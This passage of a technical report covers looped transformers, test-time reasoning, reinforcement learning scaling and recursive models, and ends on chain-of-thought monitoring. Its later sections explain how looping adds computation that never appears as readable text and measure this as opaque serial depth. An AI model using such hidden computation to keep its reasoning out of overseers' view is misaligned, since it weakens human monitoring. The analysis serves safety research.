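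Predicting text also depends on stored facts, which extra passes cannot supply, and several next words are often plausible. For many tokens, a second pass adds nothing, so a language model that runs the same number of passes on every token wastes much of its compute.

### Stopping at a different point for each token

Huginn can stop looping early without being trained to. After each pass, the software compares the probabilities for the next token with those from the previous pass. If they differ by less than a small threshold, it stops and outputs the token. With this rule, Huginn averaged 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Early stopping lowered its score on a conversation test only from 5.63 to 5.56, and on GSM8K from about 46 to 44.8 per cent. The rule saves compute, but it checks only whether the prediction has stopped changing, which can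 happen when the prediction is wrong.

In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) added an Ouro-style loop to Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary pretrained model, fine-tuned it, and measured how many tokens benefit from a second pass. The second pass lowered the loss for only about a quarter of tokens, raised it for 22 per cent, and changed it by no more than 0.001 nats for the remaining 52 per cent.

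Their system, TaH2, adds a small network that decides after each pass whether a token should have another. During training, tokens that have stopped also get an extra pass, and the network learns from whether that pass lowers the loss. The table gives the average score on ten tests covering mathematics, code, science questions and tool use.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Compute per token | Average score |
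|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 37.7 |
| Ouro-style loop, two passes | 1.91 | 37.3 |
| TaH2 without the decider, two passes | 1.99 | 39.4 |
| TaH2, up to two passes | 1.21 | 40.6 |
| TaH2, up to eight passes | 2.37 | 42.5 |

The decider improved the score while removing most of the extra compute. TaH2 also improved at larger sizes, gaining 3.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 points at 8 billion. It needed more compute to fine-tune than the ordinary model, and its answers took about a third longer when it was allowed up to two passes.

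### Adding loops to a trained model

TaH2 is one of several recent attempts to make a looped model without training it from scratch. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) started with TinyLlama, an ordinary model with 22 layers. They removed six layers, turned eight of the remaining 16 into a shared block, and trained the result on 52 billion tokens, first on web text to repair the damage from these changes and then on a mixture that included mathematics. The number of passes through the block increased gradually at the start of training, then averaged four. For comparison, they trained the ordinary model on the same tokens. Scores are percentages.

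| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 pass | 26.5 | 9.7 | 36.2 |
| Looped, 32 passes | 51.2 | 14.2 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary, 22 layers | 45.2 | 12.8 | 44.4 |

The looped model did better on mathematics with about 73 per cent of the parameters, but at 32 passes each token goes through 264 layer computations instead of 22. In separate experiments on mathematical text, looped models also beat their ordinary versions at equal training compute. McLeish and colleagues think nobody has yet solved how to build models that can use still more passes to solve harder problems than those in training.

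Developers may not need to change a model's original parameters to add a loop. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a loop installed by training an add-on with only 6 million parameters.

You et al. report less encouraging results for simple retrofits. They varied the length of the written reasoning on competition mathematics problems and counted all the compute used per answer. Models with Ouro-style and Huginn-style loops gained 2.1 to 2.3 points for each doubling of compute, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model, but were less accurate than the ordinary model wherever their compute overlapped. The fine-tuning used only 3.4 billion tokens, which may be too few for a model to learn to use a loop well. TaH2 gained 2.7 points per doubling and beat the ordinary model, scoring 15.4 per cent against 12.0 at the same compute.

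Where memory allows, a larger ordinary model is still a much better choice. With up to eight passes, the 1.7-billion-parameter TaH2 uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. TaH2 averaged 16 per cent on the competition problems, while You and colleagues' ordinary 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46 per cent. The larger model had different fine-tuning data and took more compute to pretrain, but it was already available before anyone added a loop to the smaller one.

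## How does performance scale with recursion through text?

A chain of thought is recursion through text because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the length of the reasoning. Developers have increased that length far more than they have increased the number of layers or loops. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that test-time reasoning has grown 10,000-fold since GPT-3.

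### What passes from one step to the next

A loop passes its entire internal state from one iteration to the next. Vegesna and Dahal put this state at about 100,000 bits, or roughly 6,000 numbers of 16 bits each. A written token carries about 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 131,000. By this measure, 1,000 tokens of reasoning carry less than a fifth as much information as that state.

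The comparison exaggerates the bottleneck because a new token can also use the internal values of earlier tokens through attention. Many of the 100,000 bits may also be irrelevant to the answer.

Vegesna and Dahal also object that text forces intermediate reasoning into language, while a network trained end to end could learn its own representation. They still recommend scaling depth and written reasoning together, because people can read the written part.

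### Scores that rise with the logarithm of compute

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, one against the compute used to answer and the other against the compute used in reinforcement learning. Both had logarithmic compute axes with the numbers removed. Toby Ord worked out the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Using 100 times more compute to answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent.

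To see what the first slope implies, suppose a model scores 20 per cent with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Its score with T tokens is then

S = 20 + 30·log₁₀(T/1,000).

The table also shows how much reinforcement learning the same gains would need at half the slope.

| Score | Tokens of reasoning | Or: reinforcement learning compute, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 30% | 2,150 | 4.6 |
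| 40% | 4,640 | 22 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 60% | 21,500 | 460 |
| 70% | 46,400 | 2,150 |
| 80% | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Each doubling of the reasoning length adds 9 percentage points. Going from 20 to 21 per cent takes 80 more tokens, but going from 79 to 80 per cent takes about 7,400 more. Compute rises faster than the token count because each new token attends to a longer text. In the 20-layer example, 100 times as many tokens would take several hundred times as much compute.

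The straight line cannot continue past about 460,000 tokens, where it would reach 100 per cent. Ord presumes that it is the middle of an S-shaped curve. He finds the rise from 20 to 80 per cent fairly common, with similar results for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, although some combinations of model and test level off sooner or improve more slowly. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, he argues more broadly that all forms of compute scaling need exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains, so they can continue only for a limited time.

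Extra compute at inference can also replace some of the compute used in training. Ord cites two estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute gives about the same capability as 100 times more training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that 2024 work by Snell and colleagues indicates that a smaller model can outperform a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks if it allocates its test-time compute well. The gain depends on the task and on how the system searches for answers and checks them. This substitution looks best for models that answer few questions, because a developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning with every answer.

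### When longer reasoning stops helping

More recent measurements show that longer reasoning can stop helping or reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. At 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2 and 24.8 per cent of the problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. A single problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

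Such declines depend on the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models kept high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. Finding conditions where longer reasoning hurt required new tasks. Longer reasoning also did little harm on problems where larger models do worse than smaller ones, so too much reasoning and too many parameters seem to cause different failures.

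Models write more on harder puzzles but solve fewer of them. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent on the easiest puzzles to 5.7 per cent on the hardest. Average output rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens, depending on the model, to 20,000–61,000. Longer answers were less accurate overall, with a correlation of −0.58, but this does not show that length caused the errors, because harder puzzles lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to vary it on the same problems, as *When More Thinking Hurts* did.

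Models also need more reasoning to solve larger problems. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the length of correct answers grew approximately as a power of the problem's size. Within the one family of models it studied, larger models could solve larger problems but did not use noticeably fewer tokens on the problems they solved.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why token use can rise. The first is that tasks get longer, since a task that takes a person twice as long may need about twice as many tokens. The second is that a model is pushed beyond the tasks it handles comfortably, which is much less efficient. According to the post, where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might only double the length of task a model can complete.

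Raising a current model's reasoning setting can have little effect on its score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.0 points lower at high reasoning effort, with a 95 per cent interval for the change from −3.0 to +0.7. The higher setting increased token use by only 12 per cent, which would add 1.5 points even on the o1 line.

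Repeating the whole task did not help Terra either. Combining three runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2 points, and combining them by majority vote raised it by 0.5. Using the reference answer to pick the best run for each task raised it by 4.5 points, so the runs included better answers that consensus and majority vote did not select.

### How reinforcement learning teaches long reasoning

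A model must be trained to make good use of 100,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts each practice problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. GRPO, a widely used training method, is based on this comparison within a group of attempts.

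Training doesn't require labels for the individual reasoning steps. If checking a result or trying a second approach leads to correct answers more often, training makes those behaviors more common, and the reasoning gets longer. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward.

The returns follow a different curve from ordinary pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying them, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted

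R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, so the model achieves 20 per cent of the total gain at half of C_mid, 80 per cent at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid. Most of the improvement therefore falls within a tenfold range of compute.

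Khatri and colleagues tested the formula's predictions in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. They could also predict the second half of shorter runs. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings, so small experiments that compare only current scores can favour the wrong method.

Some changes raised the performance ceiling, while others mainly helped the model reach it sooner. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when the rest of the recipe was already in use. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

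Longer reasoning also raised the ceiling. With an output limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up performing better. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so its ceiling applies only to that setup, not to reinforcement learning in general.

The saturating curve fits well, but that does not establish whether returns will level off soon. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared it with a straight line in the logarithm of compute and found that both fitted very well, because the plateau usually appears only late in training. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, and they were less reliable in coding and planning. The 100,000-hour test also extrapolated by only a factor of two. These results do not support a forecast over the next thousandfold increase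 in compute.

### Are the gains too expensive?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make use of longer reasoning, and that this makes the gains costly. In one comparison, training a model to reason raised its score somewhat at a fixed length, but letting it reason for about 30 times longer raised the score much more. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, so serving more users does not spread that cost as it does the cost of training.

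According to Ord, performance scales even worse with reinforcement learning than with compute for answering. In the o1 charts, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning was needed to match the gain from 100 times more compute for answering. A later OpenAI chart shows a similar trend, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Two comparisons between models also fit this trend. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match it. The gap in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 was similar, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

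These gains added little to total training compute at first because reinforcement learning used so much less than pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If a developer raises this share from 1 to 10 per cent, total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining compute. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 2 times pretraining compute, and the next raises it to 11 times. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025.

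Ord uses these ratios to estimate how much compute would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which came from about 100 times more pretraining compute. Matching it would take 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute might be affordable, but that further scaling would no longer be cheap.

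Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into each forward pass. But it considers the figure of 10,000 weakly supported, because the estimate rests on a few points read from charts without numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's on comparable tests, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

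The price of a given capability also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, if longer reasoning made a result 30 times more expensive, the price would return to its original level in one and a half to just over two years.

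Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different prices. Last year's best performance can become cheap while this year's best still requires very long reasoning. Falling prices count against the claim that the expense is permanent, but not against the claim that each new advance is expensive at first. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on these tests.

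### Models that call themselves

A single chain of thought has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A recursive language model avoids this limit by keeping the input outside the model. In an invented example of a run, 1,000 users have each asked one question, and the task is to list every pair who both asked about a place.

1. The software stores the questions as a variable called the prompt. The main model receives only its length, its first few lines and instructions for reading more.
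2. The model writes code to print some of the lines and see their format. The software runs the code and returns a shortened printout, so the main model's own text stays short.
3. The model writes a loop that cuts the questions into 20 batches of 50. For each batch, the loop calls another model to decide which questions are about places, and stores the answers in a second variable.
4. Ordinary code combines the answers. If 200 users asked about places, it produces 19,900 pairs without any model having to write them out.
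5. The model puts the list in a variable called Final, and the software returns its contents.

A coding agent with a tool for calling other models can make only a few calls if it has to write out each one, whereas a loop in code can make thousands.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a single call to GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. In their method, GPT-5 was the main model and called the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The table gives scores in per cent and the average cost per task. CodeQA contains questions about collections of software, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread across several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every entry in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

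| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length (tokens) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Single GPT-5 call | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
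| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Most of the gain on the first two tests comes from keeping the input outside the model. At depth 0, the system makes no calls to other models but still does far better than a single GPT-5 call. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, does as well as the recursive versions if it can read the input from a file. Recursion helps most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rises from 43.9 to 76.0 as depth increases from 0 to 3, while the average cost falls from $0.69 to $0.39. However, OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, and scores on the other tests improve little or not at all beyond depth 1.

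Costs also varied widely between runs. On OOLONG at depth 2, the average cost was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The typical recursive run cost less than a single call, but a few runs that had difficulty finding an answer raised the average above the cost of a single call. For inputs shorter than about 16,000 tokens, the recursive method had no consistent advantage.

Deeper recursion can also make results worse. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on OOLONG at depth 1 but only 26.0 at depth 2. It often makes syntax errors, and when the models it calls also write code, their errors spread to the rest of the run. Deeper recursion therefore helps only models that can already program and delegate reliably.

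The method can help with long reasoning as well as long inputs. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many dependent parts, GPT-5.2 improved from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent. Its chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With hints on how to divide the problems, it improved in every subject and reached 65.6 overall. Some of the gain may come from running code rather than recursion, since a program can search chess moves or logical possibilities directly.

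Zhang and colleagues suggest that training models to work this way could become another axis of scale. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 recursive runs from unrelated tasks, which improved its results by a median of 28 per cent. This shows that models can learn the method quickly, but establishing a scaling law would require testing many more training budgets and model sizes.

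Teams of agents extend the same idea to larger projects. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says that parallel work saves time and memory. If five independent subtasks each take the same number of tokens, five agents need about a fifth as much attention compute as one agent that keeps all the earlier text in its context. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, separates planners from workers in its agent teams so that neither fills its context with the other's details. It thinks this prevents the drift it sees in long-running single agents. How the power of such teams grows with the number of agents is still an open question, which Ord discussed in a 2026 post.

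### Can loops replace written reasoning, or add to it?

Several experiments use loops in place of written steps. The model in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) refines 150 hidden positions in parallel before it writes an answer. It answered 22.7 per cent of test questions correctly with one pass and 70.0 per cent with six, the number it was trained for. A seventh pass lowered the score to 69.3 per cent. Using more hidden positions than in training helped only a little, so neither way of adding computation helped much beyond the trained range.

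Looping a model instead of having it write out its reasoning mainly reduces waiting time. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a looped model that does about as well on four code-generation tests as one that writes out its reasoning, and answers sooner. But the looped model uses more compute and peak memory. This matches the theoretical work of Saunshi and colleagues, who show that loops can reproduce a chain of thought but need far more arithmetic. Developers also have to fix a looped model's number of passes and the size of its hidden workspace in advance, while a written chain can grow with the problem.

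*LoopCoder-v2* combines repeated passes with written reasoning. It trained 7-billion-parameter coding models on 18 trillion tokens with one to four passes, and gave a two-pass version further training in written reasoning. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. Scores are percentages.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
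|---|---|---|
| One pass | 27.4 | 43.0 |
| Two passes | 35.4 | 64.4 |
| Three passes | 28.6 | 27.6 |
| Four passes | 24.5 | 22.4 |
| Two passes, with written reasoning | 62.3 | not given |

*LoopCoder-v2* calls the combination super-additive, meaning the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Checking this requires the score of a one-pass model with written reasoning, which would be 54.3 if the two gains simply added up. The paper reports only that written reasoning did not improve the one-pass model, without giving numbers. The lack of improvement is surprising, given how much written reasoning has helped other ordinary models, and a problem with that model's fine-tuning could also explain it.

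The sharp drop after two passes may be specific to this design. To let passes run in parallel, each token's second pass starts from the previous token's state instead of its own. Every further pass repeats this mismatch but adds less benefit. For this reason, the survey *Looped Transformers* warns against applying the result to other kinds of loop. The models were also trained on the same amount of text rather than with the same compute, which gave the two-pass model an advantage over the one-pass model.

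You et al.'s experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, described earlier, is a better guide because it counted all the compute per answer while varying both the number of passes and the length of the reasoning. The looped model beat the ordinary one when a small network chose which tokens got extra passes, but not with simple loops. Looping can therefore help a model that also reasons in text, but extra passes use compute that could otherwise go to longer reasoning.

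Reinforcement learning could change that balance by teaching looped models to use long written reasoning better. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, report that earlier attempts on looped models failed, and blame the standard method for crediting only the last pass. They spread the reward over every pass of Ouro, a looped model that also writes out its reasoning. Compared with GRPO, this raised average mathematics scores by 5.8 per cent for the smaller model and 10.9 per cent for the larger one. But when *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) ran their published code in its own setup, the trained model scored lower than the starting model on all five tests, by 11 points on average.

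## Have the leading laboratories adopted looping, and what limits it?

OpenAI probably uses looping in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on 3 September 2026, though it has not officially confirmed this and the loop appears to be short. Recent looped models with published weights also make only two to four passes. Developers have reason to stop there because every pass makes the model slower and more expensive to run, and because the computation inside a loop leaves no text for people to check.

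### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The Information published the first report, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, two days before the release. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says the report described an approach like Huginn's, which runs some of the model's layers several times per token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, writes that OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing needless alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning.

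The only figure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote on 2 September that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here is the number of steps in the longest chain of operations that produces a token. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but points out that a model with more ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

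OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had about 100 layers, as other leading models do, Astra could put each token through up to 200 layer computations. OpenAI could reach that number by running 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times, or by building 200 separate layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the increase from Sol could be more or less than twofold.

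Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), last updated on 29 September, describes the training only in general terms and gives no details of the architecture.

### Why Astra's scores are not evidence for looping

Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which covers logic puzzles and generalisation, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. But OpenAI changed many things at once and has not published a comparison with an unlooped version. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Raschka thinks better training methods and data explain most of the improvement. The model's size may also have changed, but OpenAI has not disclosed it.

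Controlled experiments also suggest that looping made at most a small contribution. The largest saving that Wang and colleagues measured in *SMELT*, a compute multiplier of 1.22, equals less than two months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Tian and colleagues found no measurable gain from looping once the ordinary model had as many layers as the looped model had passes through layers.

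Kahn writes that looped models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Comparisons at equal compute support savings that large only in small models trained many times over on very little text. The figure is closer to what looping saves in parameters.

### Looped models with published weights

Nanbeige4.2-3B, the open model that runs 22 layers twice, is a clearer case because its developers have published the design. They trained it on 28 trillion tokens and released it in July 2026. Counting both passes, training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Any evidence it provides about the largest models is therefore indirect.

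According to Raschka, the two-pass design had about 75 per cent of the token efficiency of a standard architecture, so it needed about a third more text to reach the same result. Further passes brought small gains but made training slower and less stable. The developers also found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an already trained ordinary model. Loopie, another looped model from July, also makes two passes. It has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion of them for each token.

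No public statement shows that Anthropic or Google uses looping in a flagship model. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (April 2026) described OpenMythos, a program that reconstructs Claude Mythos as a looped transformer. Its developers worked from public research and speculation and have no connection with Anthropic, so OpenMythos is not evidence of what Anthropic built.

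Google has released DiffusionGemma, an open diffusion language model that uses another kind of hidden recursion. As it refines its text, it also carries an internal state from step to step. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that developers may want to avoid such recurrent architectures so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

### What a loop costs to run

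A looped model must finish every pass for one token before starting the next. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, measured the resulting delay on models with about 113 million parameters. Reading a 4,096-token prompt and writing an answer in 64 steps took 1.00 seconds with one pass and 1.97 seconds with two. Writing took almost all of that time, because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time.

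Memory can be a bigger problem than speed. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, at each layer, and later tokens use them in attention. In the 20-layer example model, with a width of 2,048 and two bytes per number, this comes to about 164 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. If the middle 16 layers run four times and every pass keeps its own keys and values, the total rises to 56 gigabytes.

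An ordinary model with 68 layers would need the same 56 gigabytes for attention keys and values, plus about 7 gigabytes for its parameters, compared with 2 gigabytes for the looped model's parameters. On a long text, looping reduces total memory from about 63 gigabytes to 58, a much smaller saving than the difference in parameters suggests. Many current models store keys and values more compactly, which makes the saving in parameters a larger share of the total.

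Letting easy tokens stop early saves arithmetic but makes it harder to serve many users at once. Chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, so servers group tokens from different users and use each fetched parameter for the whole group. Suppose half of a group of 64 tokens stop after two passes and the rest need four. For the last two passes, the chip fetches the same parameters but uses them for only 32 tokens. Because every pass uses the same parameters, software could fill the gaps with tokens on a different pass, but this requires more complicated scheduling.

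Early stopping also leaves the stored attention data incomplete. A token that stopped after two passes has no keys and values for the third and fourth, which later tokens may need. The software can substitute those from the last pass the token completed, but the model then attends to a mix of keys and values from different depths.

### One pass for each new token

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, which ByteDance published in November 2026, removes most of the delay. In an ordinary loop, a token's second pass starts from the result of its first, so the two must run in order. In the new design, every pass starts from the token's original embedding. The second pass gets its extra information from keys and values that the model calculates from the finished outputs of earlier tokens.

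A new token therefore needs only one pass through the layers, which uses the stored results of earlier tokens and adds the new token's result to the store. During training, the model still makes two passes over each text, and the loss covers the predictions from both. This teaches the model to use finished outputs as memory.

One version, U-MoLT, also splits the layers in half. The first half builds the memory and runs twice. The second half makes the prediction and runs only when the model needs one. The table gives times in seconds for the same prompt and answer as before.

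| Model | Passes over the prompt | Passes per new token | Reading the prompt | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary design, looped | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| U-MoLT | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| U-MoLT | 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

In a separate test on 7,168 tokens, dropping the second pass while generating text changed U-MoLT's loss by less than 0.001 nats. The single-pass method also stores no more attention data than an ordinary model. But the researchers timed very small models serving one request at a time, so the results may not carry over to a large model on a busy server.

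The design also learned more from each token. With 700 million parameters, U-MoLT needed 233 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached with 400 billion, a token efficiency of 1.7. But two passes roughly double the compute per training token, so U-MoLT used about 16 per cent more compute to reach that loss. A run planned to end at 233 billion tokens might have done somewhat better, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

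The best use of the extra compute depends on which resource the developer needs to save. The table compares models after training on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better.

| Model | Approximate training compute | Compute per new token | Perplexity over 10 kinds of text | Average accuracy on 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.7 billion parameters | 1 | 1 | 15.64 | 56.6% |
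| U-MoLT, 0.7 billion parameters | 2 | about 1 | 14.86 | 59.1% |
| Ordinary, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.1 | 2.1 | 13.86 | 61.2% |

With nearly the same training compute, the larger ordinary model did better than the looped one, but it needs about twice as much compute per token it generates. U-MoLT lets developers use more training compute to get a better model without increasing the compute needed to run it. They do much the same when they train small models on far more text than is optimal under Chinchilla's law.

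### How much hidden computation a model can do

Companies use chains of thought to check what their models are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, because it cannot otherwise carry out a long series of steps. Looping weakens this argument by adding steps that never appear as text.

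Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of these hidden steps. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to a single number, and mark the points where people can read the result. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so they calculate upper bounds from circuits they can write down.

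A circuit can add n numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ n steps. A unit that multiplies four inputs by its parameters, adds the products and applies a function therefore has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound on the depth of the whole model is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the length adds only eight steps.

The bound is only 2.6 times as high for the 27-billion-parameter version as for the 1-billion one. At that rate, a developer would need about 11 times as many parameters to double the depth of an ordinary model. Running every layer twice doubles the depth without adding parameters. Adding experts need not increase depth. An automated version of the calculation, which produces somewhat higher figures, gives a bound of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B but only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and 28 layers.

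Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar measure and gives a simple approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4·⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

The table applies it to a text of 4,096 tokens, counting every repeated layer. In the last row, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input 1,000 times before writing anything.

| Model | Layer computations between readable tokens | Approximate opaque serial depth |
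|---|---|---|
| 20-layer example, with or without written reasoning | 20 | 1,500 |
| The same model, with 16 layers run four times | 68 | 5,000 |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 132 | 10,700 |
| Huginn, 64 passes | 260 | 21,100 |
| 20-layer example, 1,000 hidden reasoning steps | 20,000 | 1.5 million |

Written reasoning does not increase depth, however long it gets, because every written token is a readable point. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Short loops stay below that level, but hidden reasoning that runs from token to token goes far above it.

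Opaque serial depth measures the most a model could do out of sight, which may be more than it actually does. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found little evidence that Huginn used its passes for step-by-step reasoning. In the discussion under *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, one reader who had experimented with Ouro 2.6B reported that its prediction was the same after every pass for more than 95 per cent of tokens. The measure can also mislead because it counts all sequential steps equally. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, since the extra steps involve very little arithmetic.

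### Why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

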